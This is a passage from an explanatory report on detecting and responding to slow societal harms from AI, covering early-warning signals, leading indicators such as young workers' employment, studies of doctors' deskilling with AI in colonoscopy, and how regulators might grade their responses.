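Slowing down can occur even when no abrupt change follows. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) describes a model in which grazing gradually reduces a population. Variance and autocorrelation both rise for a while, but the model has no threshold and the population changes smoothly throughout. The paper also describes the opposite problem, a model population whose variance falls as it approaches sudden extinction, which would falsely reassure someone waiting for variance to rise.

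A large enough shock can also push a system into another state when it has not been losing resilience. Its recovery then does not slow down beforehand. In the lake, a single large influx of fertilizer might cause such a shift.

Early-warning signals can fail in two ways when conditions change quickly. Sometimes a system fails because conditions change faster than it can adapt, although it could have coped with the same change over a longer period. It never comes close to losing stability under current conditions, so its recovery doesn't slow. In other cases the system does approach a tipping point, but so quickly that the warning comes too late to be useful. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (Pavithran and Sujith, 2021) measured this second problem in a one-meter air duct containing an electrically heated wire mesh. Above a certain heating power, the air abruptly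 begins to vibrate loudly. Autocorrelation rose well before that happened, but the faster the voltage increased, the shorter the warning was. The paper concluded that at very fast rates there might be no time to act.

AI use may be spreading too fast for analysts to detect early-warning signals in time. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that it took only about three years to reach half of all biomedical abstracts. If scientific publishing has a tipping point, the field could have passed it before an analyst had enough monthly data to fill two of the time windows used to calculate the signals.

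### Which systems affected by AI could qualify

A system would have a reasonable chance of giving a useful signal only if it were under slowly changing pressure, had two or more stable states, and had a long record of frequent measurements of the right quantity. The table gives a rough judgment of four candidates.

| System | Slow pressure? | Alternative stable states? | Long, dense record? |
|---|---|---|---|
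| A public question-and-answer website | Partly, since AI assistants drew users away within a few years | Plausible, because people ask where others answer | Yes, often daily activity from before ChatGPT |
| Training of new staff in a profession | Yes | Plausible, because people train for jobs that they expect to exist | Rarely, as most figures are annual |
| Public trust in news | Yes | Unclear | Rarely, as surveys are infrequent |
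| One person's reliance on an assistant | Often | Unclear | Possibly in company logs, but without the years before use |

The website is probably the best candidate. A busy site attracts experts, whose answers attract more questions, but if the site goes quiet, experts and askers have little reason to return. An analyst could measure how long activity takes to recover after holidays or technical failures. There are also many such sites, so researchers could compare those that emptied with those that survived and draw an ROC curve, which they can't do for society as a whole.

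The larger systems that Kulveit and colleagues worry about, such as governments that no longer depend on their citizens, are less suited to early-warning signals in every respect. Nobody has established that these systems have tipping points, and the records are short. A monthly survey that began when ChatGPT came out would have about 49 readings by December 2026, barely enough to calculate a signal over a single window.

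None of the studies described here tested these signals on AI's social effects, and it is unclear whether anyone has. The closest human studies are those of the students and the epilepsy patients, and the better-controlled of the two found almost nothing.

Measuring recovery directly may be more useful. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe experiments in which researchers disturb a system slightly and time its return, and they consider this recovery time the most direct sign of approaching instability. Outages of AI services already create such disturbances. A hospital or software company could record how much its work slows during each outage and how long recovery takes. If a two-hour outage set work back half a day one year and two days the next, the organization would know that it was becoming less able to cope, whether or not a tipping point lay ahead. O'Brien and colleagues similarly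 favor tracking the stability of lakes over trying to predict critical transitions.

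## Leading indicators

The time an organization takes to recover from an AI outage shows how dependent it has already become. Acting before it becomes dependent requires a leading indicator, which changes before the harm occurs. Policymakers need such indicators because they face what the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

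### One causal chain

Suppose the junior lawyers at a firm start having an AI system write the first draft of every contract. They get less practice, so their drafting gradually gets worse. Then the system fails, or makes a mistake that only a skilled drafter would catch, and the firm sends out bad contracts.

If bad contracts are the harm, delegation, practice and skill are leading indicators. The error rate in contracts drafted during outages is a coincident indicator, because it rises as the harm occurs. Compensation claims are a lagging indicator, since a client may not discover a bad clause until a dispute years later. These labels depend on the harm, so if the firm cared about the loss of skill itself, a drafting test would be a coincident indicator and bad contracts would be a lagging indicator.

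Earlier stages give more warning but are less reliable, because any link in the chain may break. For example, juniors might use the time they save to work on harder clauses and become better drafters. The next table uses invented lead times and assumes that each of the three links has an 80 percent chance of holding.

| Indicator | Lead time before bad contracts | Chance that bad contracts follow |
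|---|---|---|
| Share of first drafts delegated to AI | 4.5 years | 51% |
| Hours of unaided drafting | 4 years | 64% |
| Score on an unaided drafting test | 2 years | 80% |

If the firm needs three years to change how it trains people, the drafting test comes too late. Hours of practice are the best indicator because they are the latest stage that still leaves enough time. The firm could use delegation, which comes earlier and is easier to measure, as a prompt to start giving the drafting test.

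Few organizations record hours of unaided practice, and direct measurements of skill are rare, although the endoscopy study in the next section includes one. The emotional attachment and personal crises that researchers rated in Claude conversations might be early signs of private harms, but nobody has shown that they appear before the harms do.

### What a leading indicator has to pass

A leading indicator needs a mechanism that explains why it should move before the harm does. Without one, nobody can tell when the indicator has stopped predicting the harm. If the law firm began testing juniors every month without AI, their skill could recover while delegation to AI stayed high, and a monitor who understood the mechanism would know to stop relying on delegation as an indicator.

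A leading indicator has to give more warning than the response takes, even in the worst plausible case. An indicator that gives four years' warning on average may give only one year when AI use spreads quickly.

The hardest requirement for a leading indicator is a low rate of false alarms on data not used to choose it. Suppose an analyst searches 200 unrelated statistics for any that rose before a particular crisis. If each has a 10 percent chance of rising in a given period, about 20 will match by luck, and some of those will have a plausible explanation. Checking the 20 against a second crisis would leave about two, and a third would probably eliminate those. The analyst therefore needs to test the indicator on several crises, and on quiet periods when it should not have risen.

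An indicator that hasn't been tested on data from before generative AI can give a false alarm. The Takeoff Tracker, part of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), follows 12 American statistics for signs of explosive growth driven by AI. In May 2026, two counted as strong evidence, three as mild evidence and seven as no evidence. One of the two is the rising share of income that goes to owners of capital. That share was already rising long before generative AI, so the same rule might have produced strong evidence of an AI takeoff before such AI existed. Taking all 12 statistics together, the lab sees no decisive evidence of takeoff.

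### Asking experts where to look

When there is no history to search, people who understand parts of the mechanism have to explain it. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a method for collecting their knowledge. The title refers to the birds that miners once took underground to detect bad air. The method starts from an event that someone already worries about and has three steps.

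**Expert elicitation.** Researchers ask a varied group of experts what would have to happen before the event could occur. Cremer and Whittlestone advise asking people only about what they know. A machine learning researcher can describe the limitations of the methods they use every day, but has no special knowledge of when AI will transform society. The researchers then treat overcoming each limitation as a milestone.

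To make a causal graph, the experts draw the milestones as points and connect them with arrows. An arrow from A to B means at least that progress on A allows further progress on B. The experts can draw separate graphs and merge them in discussion, or build one together and vote where they disagree.

The group looks for canaries, which are nodes that affect many others. One kind of canary has many outgoing arrows, so reaching it opens several routes to the event. Another is a bottleneck that every route to a later milestone must pass through.

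Cremer and Whittlestone's example for political systems is the use of language models to manipulate voters. Researchers would first interview people who run online influence campaigns, since they know what holds them back. In 2021, one likely answer was that targeted voters stopped replying once they realized they were talking to a bot. Better language ability would remove that obstacle. Specialists in language technology, linguistics and evolutionary biology would then map the milestones towards a convincing bot. Cremer and Whittlestone suggest that sentiment analysis, the ability to recognize emotion in text, might turn out to be a canary, or early warning sign. Regulators could then monitor research on it or restrict access to it.

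Cremer and Whittlestone wrote this example themselves, without an expert panel, to illustrate the method. For a second example, on human-level AI, they used interviews with 25 experts but drew the arrows themselves.

ChatGPT appeared the year after Cremer and Whittlestone published the voter example, and fluent conversation stopped being much of an obstacle. A regulator watching for that milestone would have had little time between the warning and the point when the technology became widely available. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that their method assumes a delay between milestones and that very rapid progress may follow some canaries. They would accept some false positives to miss less. They also warn that a good map of the obstacles could help developers overcome them faster.

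For cumulative harm, the points on the graph would have to be changes in people and institutions instead of AI capabilities. A milestone in AI research usually has one meaning, but a social statistic such as hours of practice can fall because of AI, a recession or a new training scheme. To choose good canaries, experts would therefore need to count the arrows coming into each point as well as those going out, because every cause unrelated to AI can produce false alarms. They should also write an estimated delay on each arrow, which Cremer and Whittlestone leave to future work. A point with many outgoing arrows is important, but it is useless as a warning if its effects follow after only two months.

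### Measuring the capacity to cope

Another approach avoids predicting the harm and measures how badly a society would take it. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, adapt it from research on natural disasters and infrastructure, where people often have to judge resilience before any shock has tested it. They sort indicators into three groups:

- **Vulnerability** covers background conditions that make a society easier to harm. For cyberattacks, this includes how heavily the country relies on digital services.
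- **Coping capacity** covers what is available immediately after a shock, such as incident response teams and the speed at which organizations install security patches.
- **Adaptive capacity** covers longer-term measures, such as training new security specialists or requiring safer software.

The framework may be more useful for slow harms than its sample indicators suggest, since they cover only cyberattacks and chemical and biological attacks, which are sudden. In Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating disruptions, the loss of capacity to cope is the first half of the catastrophe and comes before any dramatic event. A regulator could track this loss directly. For the law firm, vulnerability would be the share of contracts that rely on AI, coping capacity the number of lawyers who can draft without it, and adaptive capacity the amount of unaided practice in the training program. If coping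 capacity fell for five years while contracts stayed good, the firm would have a warning that it could not get from any measure of harm.

Gandhi and colleagues applied the framework to Australia using public data. They found several weaknesses, including in its stockpiles for health emergencies, but could not say whether Australia was resilient enough, because there is no agreed level of adequate resilience and they had no comparable scores for other countries. Many of their sources were rankings, which are poor indicators of a harm that affects every country, since Australia could keep the same place while all countries became weaker. The framework also describes a single point in time, and they leave repeated measurement to later versions.

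Choosing proxies is also difficult. One suggestion is to estimate a country's supply of cybersecurity professionals by counting its users of GitHub, a website where programmers share code. AI now lets people with little training produce software, so that count could rise while the number of people able to respond to an attack fell. Gandhi and colleagues also do not say how to weight the indicators, which is hard to do without past shocks to learn from.

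### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known candidate for a leading indicator of AI's social effects is the employment of early-career workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen studied it in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2025), using records from ADP, which runs payroll for about one in six American workers. Payroll records arrive within weeks and show each person's age and occupation, a combination that official statistics rarely offer so quickly.

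The economists ranked occupations by an existing score of how much language models could help with their tasks, and divided them into five groups. Software developers and customer service representatives are in the most exposed group, while nursing aides are among the less exposed. The economists then tracked employment in each group by age, starting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022. By September 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 6 percent, while employment of older workers in those occupations had risen by 6 to 9 percent.

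Some of this could reflect trouble at particular companies. If technology firms employ many young people in exposed jobs and then have a bad year, the data will look as though AI had replaced those workers. The economists therefore also compared workers within the same firm in the same month, and found that employment of young people in the most exposed occupations had fallen 16 percent relative to those in the least exposed.

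*No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) reported a gap of 19 percent. This figure comes from a simpler comparison without the controls for each firm, so it does not show that the gap grew from 16 percent.

| Comparison | Data to mid-2025 | Data to autumn 2025 | Data to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed and less exposed young workers | 15% | – | 19% |
| The same, within firms | 13% | 16% | Sensitive to the method |

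Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. This left employment in the most exposed groups 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Just over half of the gap in growth comes from lost jobs, and the rest from growth that the exposed occupations missed.

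None of this is visible in total employment. People aged 22 to 25 held only 7.4 percent of the jobs in the sample, so even if all of them had worked in exposed occupations, an 11 percent fall in their employment would have reduced the total by 0.8 percent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no widespread displacement and little change in base pay. The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, with little change in how many leave, and it is concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them.

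#### Did it start too early?

The most damaging objection is that vacancies began falling before ChatGPT's release. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, analyzed 238 million American job postings and found that vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before the release. They attribute the fall to interest rates, which the Federal Reserve began raising that March. About 38 percent of workers in those occupations are in information, finance or professional services, which they consider sensitive to borrowing costs, compared with under 2 percent in the least exposed occupations. They also find it implausible that companies reorganized their work within months of a chatbot's launch. Both work for Google, which has an interest in the answer, but anyone with the postings data can check the dates.

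A general hiring freeze can look like the replacement of young workers. If an occupation has equal numbers of people at every age from 22 to 65 and hires nobody for a year, the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, because the 22-year-olds turn 23 and no one replaces them. Older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, find that with controls for each firm, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and they accept that other factors explain at least some of the earlier fall. They are less persuaded that interest rates explain the decline. Using data from a study that Iscenko and Curto Millet cite as support, they find that exposed occupations are on average less sensitive to interest rates. For example, construction is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure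 to AI. These data can't settle the question, because they use broad occupational categories and do not separate young workers from old. Better evidence against the interest-rate explanation is that the gap kept widening through mid-2026, long after rates had peaked.

The hiring-freeze argument implies that the gap should eventually stop widening. Suppose hiring in an occupation drops by 20 percent and stays at that lower level. Each year, a smaller group of new 22-year-olds replaces a full-sized one, so the number of workers aged 22 to 25 falls by 5 percent of its original level a year for four years and then levels off. If exposed occupations cut their hiring in 2022 and nothing else happened, their young workforce should stop falling behind by about the end of 2026. If the gap kept widening through 2027, there would have to be a further cause, which might be AI. The 19 percent figure is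 too early to distinguish a one-time hiring cut from a further cause.

The slump of early 2020 can be used to test indicators for false alarms, because generative AI could not have caused it. Iscenko and Curto Millet find that job postings fell further in AI-exposed occupations then too, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that exposure didn't predict young people's employment in that period. Both may be right, because one study counts vacancies and the other counts workers. If so, postings give earlier warnings than employment data but also more false alarms.

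#### Remote work and the other studies

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, propose a different cause. Jobs that AI can help with are often jobs that people can do from home, and companies may prefer experienced staff for those. Using records of 243 million hires and 407 million postings, they tested the two explanations separately and then together. On its own, a large difference in either AI exposure or suitability for home working predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When the model included both, the effect of home working remained, but the effect of AI shrank and was often indistinguishable from zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that their gap remains after they control for remote work. The two studies measure different outcomes, one a share of hires and the other a number of employees, but the conflict between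 their findings, both from large datasets, is still unresolved.

The Harvard economist David Deming also doubts that AI is the cause. He dates the start of the decline to about six months before ChatGPT, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026).

Government records support the finding that young workers' employment fell more than they support AI as the cause. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, uses data that cover employers far more completely than one payroll company's records can. In the industries and states most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12 percent over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. Tucker estimates that monetary policy could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline. Hiring also fell almost immediately after the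 release, which again seems too soon for companies to have adopted AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab adds that some of these trends may predate ChatGPT in adjusted figures.

Company-level evidence also conflicts. In an American study included in the lab's summary, junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with those that didn't. A Danish study found the same pattern by age, but it was no stronger at firms that encouraged staff to use AI. The Danish result is harder to reconcile with AI replacing young workers, because the pattern should then have been strongest at the firms that used AI most.

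Studies of unemployment have found less. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined the summer of 2026, the first in which they thought AI use at work might be common enough to matter. Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees, even when the count included people who wanted a job but weren't looking. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen for young workers with and without degrees, which suggests a cause other than AI. Comparing workers by whether they have a degree is imperfect, because some jobs exposed to AI, such as customer service, don't require one.

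Unemployment may also be a poor indicator this early. A graduate who would have become a programmer may take a job in a shop or stay at university, and in either case would not count as unemployed. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reported in late November that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring instead of higher unemployment. Job postings probably change first, then hires, then the number of young employees, and unemployment last, if at all.

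Brynjolfsson and colleagues now describe their results as "early, descriptive indicators" and make no causal claim. They note that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that it is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys, and that some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use. A fair reading is that young people in exposed occupations have lost ground, and that AI could account for anywhere from a little to most of that loss.

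#### What the indicator would lead

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates its figures monthly, presents young workers' employment as a possible leading indicator for the whole economy. It would work as one only if employment losses spread from young workers to older ones. So far there is only weak evidence of a similar pattern up to age 34, and experienced workers in some exposed occupations are doing well. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* notes that AI could also create new occupations that today's categories miss. Nobody knows how far in advance the indicator would warn of wider harm, because that harm has not occurred.

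Employment among young workers is a better-founded indicator when used more narrowly, to predict shortages of experienced staff. A profession's experts in ten years will come from today's beginners, so a smaller intake now means a shortage then, unless people enter later or AI removes the need for them. This is the lock-in that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and young employment would give perhaps a decade's warning of it. For this purpose it matters little whether AI, interest rates or remote work reduced the intake, though the cause does matter when choosing a remedy.

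The dashboard will lose its baseline from before ChatGPT in about December 2027 unless the lab keeps an older sample alongside the new one. It includes only firms with five years of continuous records and moves this five-year window forward each month, so the window will by then no longer include November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. Losing the baseline would weaken the dashboard for either purpose, just as the evidence on the hiring freeze becomes most informative.

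### A leading indicator already tied to action

Bank regulators have used a leading indicator for more than a decade. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, wanted them to build up extra capital during lending booms so that they could absorb losses afterwards. Capital here is money from shareholders, which a bank can lose without failing to repay its depositors. As a guide to when a boom is under way, the committee chose the credit-to-GDP gap:

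gap = (credit ÷ annual GDP × 100) − long-run trend

Credit means everything households and non-financial companies owe. If they owe 150 percent of GDP and the trend is 144 percent, the gap is 6 percentage points. When lending outpaces the economy for years, more and more of it probably goes to people who can't repay.

The trend is the difficult part. Statisticians fit a smooth curve with a method called the Hodrick–Prescott filter, which chooses the trend values *T* that minimize

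sum of (*ratio* − *T*)² + *λ* × sum of (changes in the slope of *T*)²

The first sum is large when the curve is far from the data, and the second is large when the curve bends. A higher *λ* makes the curve straighter. Economists normally use 1,600 for quarterly data on ordinary business cycles, but the Basel Committee set it at 400,000 because credit booms last much longer. Each quarter's trend uses only data available up to that quarter, because a regulator would have no later data when making a decision.

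The guide has two thresholds. Below a gap of 2 points, banks need no extra capital. Above 10 points, they need the full 2.5 percent of their assets, weighted by risk. In between, the requirement rises in a straight line:

extra capital = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8

A gap of 6 points therefore gives 1.25 percent. Banks get up to a year to raise the capital, so the committee set the lower threshold at 2 points, which it wanted the gap to pass at least two to three years before a crisis. National regulators then use their judgment and can depart from the formula.

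#### Its record

Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, an organization owned by central banks, proposed a version of the gap in 2002 based on earlier crises, so the 2008 crisis tested it on new data. The gap was far above 10 points in Spain and Ireland before the crisis. It gave no warning in Germany because German banks lost much of their money on foreign assets, which the gap doesn't capture because it measures only domestic lending.

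Across some 40 economies since 1970, the credit-to-GDP gap has predicted banking crises with an area under the detection curve of roughly 0.8, where 0.5 would be guessing. That is good for an economic indicator, but because crises are rare, most of its alarms may still be false. China's gap reached about 30 points in 2016, and no general banking crisis followed within the next three years. Regulators can tolerate false alarms because the response is gradual, and a bank that turns out to hold more capital than it needed bears only a moderate cost.

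#### Objections to the trend

The estimated trend is least reliable at the end of the record, which is the only part a regulator can act on. In 2011 the Federal Reserve economists Rochelle Edge and Ralf Meisenzahl showed that later revisions to the US credit-to-GDP gap were as large as the gap itself, mostly because new data had changed the estimated trend. The economist James Hamilton argues that the Hodrick-Prescott filter, which is used to estimate the trend, creates patterns that aren't in the data and that nobody should use it.

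A long enough rise in lending also pulls the trend upward and shrinks the gap, as happens with the rolling baselines in the section on trend alarms. After a crash the trend stays high for years, so the gap stays negative even if risky lending has resumed. The British gap was well below zero in July 2023, when the Bank of England's requirement reached 2 percent, so the bank was not following the formula. A recession makes the gap too large, because a fall in GDP raises the ratio even when nobody has borrowed more.

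Defenders of the gap reply that it only has to predict crises with the data available at the time, not measure excess credit accurately. Comparisons with other ways of estimating the trend, including Hamilton's, have not found one that clearly predicts better. This is a good answer, but they can give it only because they have past crises to test the methods against.

### No past crises to test against

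AI monitors don't yet have a record of how often an indicator moves before a lasting AI harm, because no country has been through one from start to finish. Iscenko and Curto Millet show only that an indicator sometimes moves without AI, since postings for AI-exposed jobs also fell in 2020. Unlike the thresholds of 2 and 10 points, a threshold of 19 percent, or any other, would therefore be a guess.

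Economists also agree on what the banking indicator is meant to predict. They argue about the dates of particular banking crises, but they can usually recognize a crisis from bank failures and rescues. No comparable definition exists for a profession that has lost its skills or a public that has lost its judgment. Credit statistics go back decades in many countries and follow similar rules, whereas the ADP sample covers five years in one country, and the firms in it change every month.

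Studying smaller units, such as occupations, could supply some of the missing history. The ADP data include more than 730 occupations, and employment of young workers may collapse in some and recover in others. Researchers could choose an indicator and a threshold using half of the occupations and test them on the other half. A single rise in interest rates affects hundreds of occupations at once, so they are far from 730 independent cases, which weakens the test. Earlier waves of automation in offices and factories would add cases with different technologies and economic conditions.

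Monitors could also start building a record of predictions now. Cremer and Whittlestone note that the accuracy of their method will become clear only by trying it and tracking its predictions, and the same is true of using young workers' employment as an indicator. The Stanford lab could publish a forecast, for example that in occupations where the gap among 22- to 25-year-olds exceeds 20 percent, employment of 26- to 30-year-olds will fall within three years. Employment in the older group could also fall simply because a smaller intake has aged into it, so to identify displacement, the forecast would have to specify that people already in those jobs will leave faster than before. The lab could then count the occupations where the forecast was wrong as well as those where it was right.

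## From alarm to action

In the invented example, the cumulative sum triggers the alarm in week 22, which is 78 weeks before the average would reach the harm limit. In that time the regulator has to check the data, find out whether the assistant is responsible, choose a response and see whether it worked.

Checking the data takes days. If the ratings of the fixed archive and the negative controls haven't moved, the rise is probably real, and staff then have to find the cause. The assistant may have changed, but a recession could also have put more of its users in distress.

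### Is AI the cause?

An alarm compares the present with the past, and AI is never the only thing that has changed. To isolate AI's effect, someone has to compare people who differ in their exposure to it but are otherwise alike.

The most reliable way to measure an AI's effect is to introduce it at different times in different places, choosing at random which places wait. In late 2022, the US Veterans Health Administration bought more than 100 devices that use AI to spot growths during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. It couldn't afford them for every medical center, so it picked the centers at random, according to MedPath, a website that lists clinical trials. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, compared 42 centers that had the devices with 97 that didn't. The share of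 colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, rose from 50.7 to 54.9 percent with the devices and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 percent without them. Whatever lowered the rate in the second group presumably affected the first group too, so the best estimate of the devices' effect is the 4.2-point rise plus the 0.7-point fall, or 4.9 percentage points.

The invented regulator could do the same with a feature it suspects, such as long-term memory. The company would switch memory off for a random half of users, and the regulator would rate 100,000 conversations a week from each half. If memory caused the whole rise, the half with memory would average 98 severe conversations a week and the half without it 80. After four weeks the total gap would be about 72 conversations, or 2.7 standard deviations, and after eight weeks chance would be a very unlikely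 explanation.

This works for harms that respond within weeks and stay with the user, but not when the effects spill over to the comparison group. If half the law firms in a city stop training juniors, fewer people study law, and the firms that never used AI also run short of staff.

A dose-response comparison tests whether heavier use goes with more harm. It needs no planning before launch, but people choose how much they use the product, as they did in the chatbot study by Fang and colleagues. Randomly assigning limits on session length would remove that problem. Even if harm didn't rise with use, the product could still be harmful, since a little use might already do all the damage.

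In a withdrawal test, researchers take the AI away and measure how well people perform without it. Drug safety specialists call stopping a suspect drug "dechallenge", and they sometimes give the drug again to see whether the symptom returns. The AI test answers two questions that are easy to confuse. Performance just after the withdrawal shows how dependent people have become, and performance some months later shows whether they recover. If a skill never comes back, AI may still have caused the loss.

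### The Polish colonoscopy study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known measurement of lost skill. The researchers studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The clinics introduced AI between November 25 and December 14, 2021, and from then on it was automatically turned on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with those from AI-off days in the three months after it. They excluded each clinic's first 100 procedures to allow for the time doctors needed to get used to the system.

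Before AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent). Afterwards, when working without it, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent). That is a fall of 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points. Adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed the result.

The study's weakness is that no clinics without AI took part. On January 1, 2022, midway through, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program. This freed capacity, and the four clinics examined 1,382 patients in the second period, with or without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Many came off waiting lists and may have differed from earlier patients in unrecorded ways. The reason for referral is unknown for 37 percent of the unaided cases, and nobody recorded how long the doctors spent looking. The steepest fall, from 39.7 to 27.6 percent, was at the clinic that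 had started highest, and unusually high rates tend to be followed by lower ones.

On days when the doctors used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, which is also below the 28.4 percent from before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that trials have overstated the benefit of AI, because the unaided doctors in those trials were already out of practice. But the rate would also have fallen on both kinds of day if the later patients had fewer adenomas. The difference between 25.3 and 28.4 could be chance, so this is only a hint. Data from four similar clinics without AI would have done much to show which explanation is right.

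#### Replies and later studies

In a letter with the same title as the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the finding but dispute that it must be bad. They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practice that part less and attend to other things, and that this becomes unsafe only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the tool is absent or wrong. They want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately, and to schedule regular practice with the AI off. Replying to this and other letters, the Polish researchers call their work "hypothesis-generating" and say that trials must show whether the effect is real.

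A Norwegian trial has since run a withdrawal test. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The researchers counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
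|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after AI was removed than before it was introduced. But the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The trial also had no comparison group, so ordinary learning over two years could have masked some loss.

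Both results may be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the AI is gone. If so, the harm is reversible and much less alarming. But a hospital that keeps its AI would still have weaker doctors when the system fails.

A three-year Japanese study found that doctors' unaided detection kept improving. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this reassuring. A letter in the same journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), disagreed because doctors without AI had found invasive cancers at more than twice the rate. The American rollout measured only what doctors achieved with AI available, and Dominitz and colleagues say its effect on skill remains undetermined. *Bridging the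 Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review from September 2026, calls the evidence inconsistent, which seems fair. Almost five years after the clinics switched on their AI, the evidence is still inconclusive, even though detection is far easier to measure than judgment or trust.

### How much proof to require

Someone therefore has to decide whether to act on evidence like this or wait for better. Let *p* be the probability that AI is causing the harm, *L* the loss that acting now would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of acting if it isn't. Acting has the better expected result when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means

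*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

Suppose failing to prevent a loss of skill would leave a hospital 19 units worse off than preventing it, while holding a monthly day of practice without AI unnecessarily would cost 1 unit. The practice day is worthwhile if the probability of skill loss is above 5 percent. If removing the AI altogether would prevent the same loss but cost 19 units when unnecessary, the probability would have to exceed 50 percent. The same evidence can therefore justify practice days without justifying removal of the AI.

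People who favor acting early often appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage. According to Williams and Scurrell, developers put off dealing with slow harms most of all, because these "surface slowly and attribute poorly". Supporters of early action can therefore argue that requiring firm proof of cause would exempt the harms that take longest to prove, and that during the wait, the unexposed people needed for a comparison would become exposed too.

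The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long objected that precaution gives no guidance when acting is also risky. Colonoscopy is an example. By the Veterans Health Administration's own figures, if it had removed its devices because of the Polish result, doctors would have missed adenomas in roughly 49 more patients per 1,000. Nobody has yet shown that finding these extra adenomas prevents cancer, but it might.

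The evidence has led to opposite advice about trainees. Pedersen and colleagues would give them AI first, because trainees gain the most from it. An editorial on the American study, described in Calafiore's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (2026), warns that AI could hide a trainee's lack of skill until someone takes the AI away, and questions whether trainees should have it at all. Neither side has followed doctors who learned with AI from their first day.

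Much of this dispute seems to come from people picturing different responses. Someone who takes "act" to mean a ban will want stronger proof than someone who takes it to mean a monthly practice day. The disagreement over *L* is harder to resolve because nobody knows how much of the harm will be permanent. Waiting can be worthwhile if it brings better evidence, but that requires someone to run the comparison in the meantime.

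### Grading the response in advance

If small steps need less proof than large ones, the regulator can order them by size and specify the evidence each requires. The invented regulator's plan might look like this.

| Step | Evidence required | Response | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| More measurement | The cumulative sum reaches its limit | Larger samples, interviews with users, a comparison group | Staff find the cause, or the sum stays at zero for 12 weeks |
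| Restriction for some users | The rise is real and concentrated in one group | For example, no long-term memory for teenagers | The group's rate stays at its baseline for 12 weeks |
| Changed product | A comparison shows that a feature or version is responsible | An earlier version, or a retrained one | The new version does better in a randomized test |
| Halt | The average passes 140, or the earlier steps fail | Withdrawal of the feature or model | An outside body approves its return |

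The plan also has to cover cases where the cause stays unclear, which may be most of them. The regulator could decide that if the average passes 120 and nobody has found another explanation, the product change goes ahead. The standard of proof then falls as the harm approaches its limit, and a company can't delay the change by prolonging the argument about cause.

Agreeing on all this before an alarm makes it easier to be reasonable about the costs, because nobody yet knows whose product will be affected. It also gives people time to prepare what the response requires. For example, a company can return to an earlier version only if it has kept one that is safe and that users would accept.

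After an alarm has been acted on, someone has to check whether the response worked. Comparing counts before and after will make it look more effective than it was, because alarms tend to sound on unusually high readings. If the average is 110 and one week's count of 125 sets off a level trigger, the next count will probably be nearer 110 even if nobody does anything. The regulator can avoid this mistake by applying the response to a random half of users first, and by stating in advance how far the count should fall and by when.

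### Monitoring without a plan

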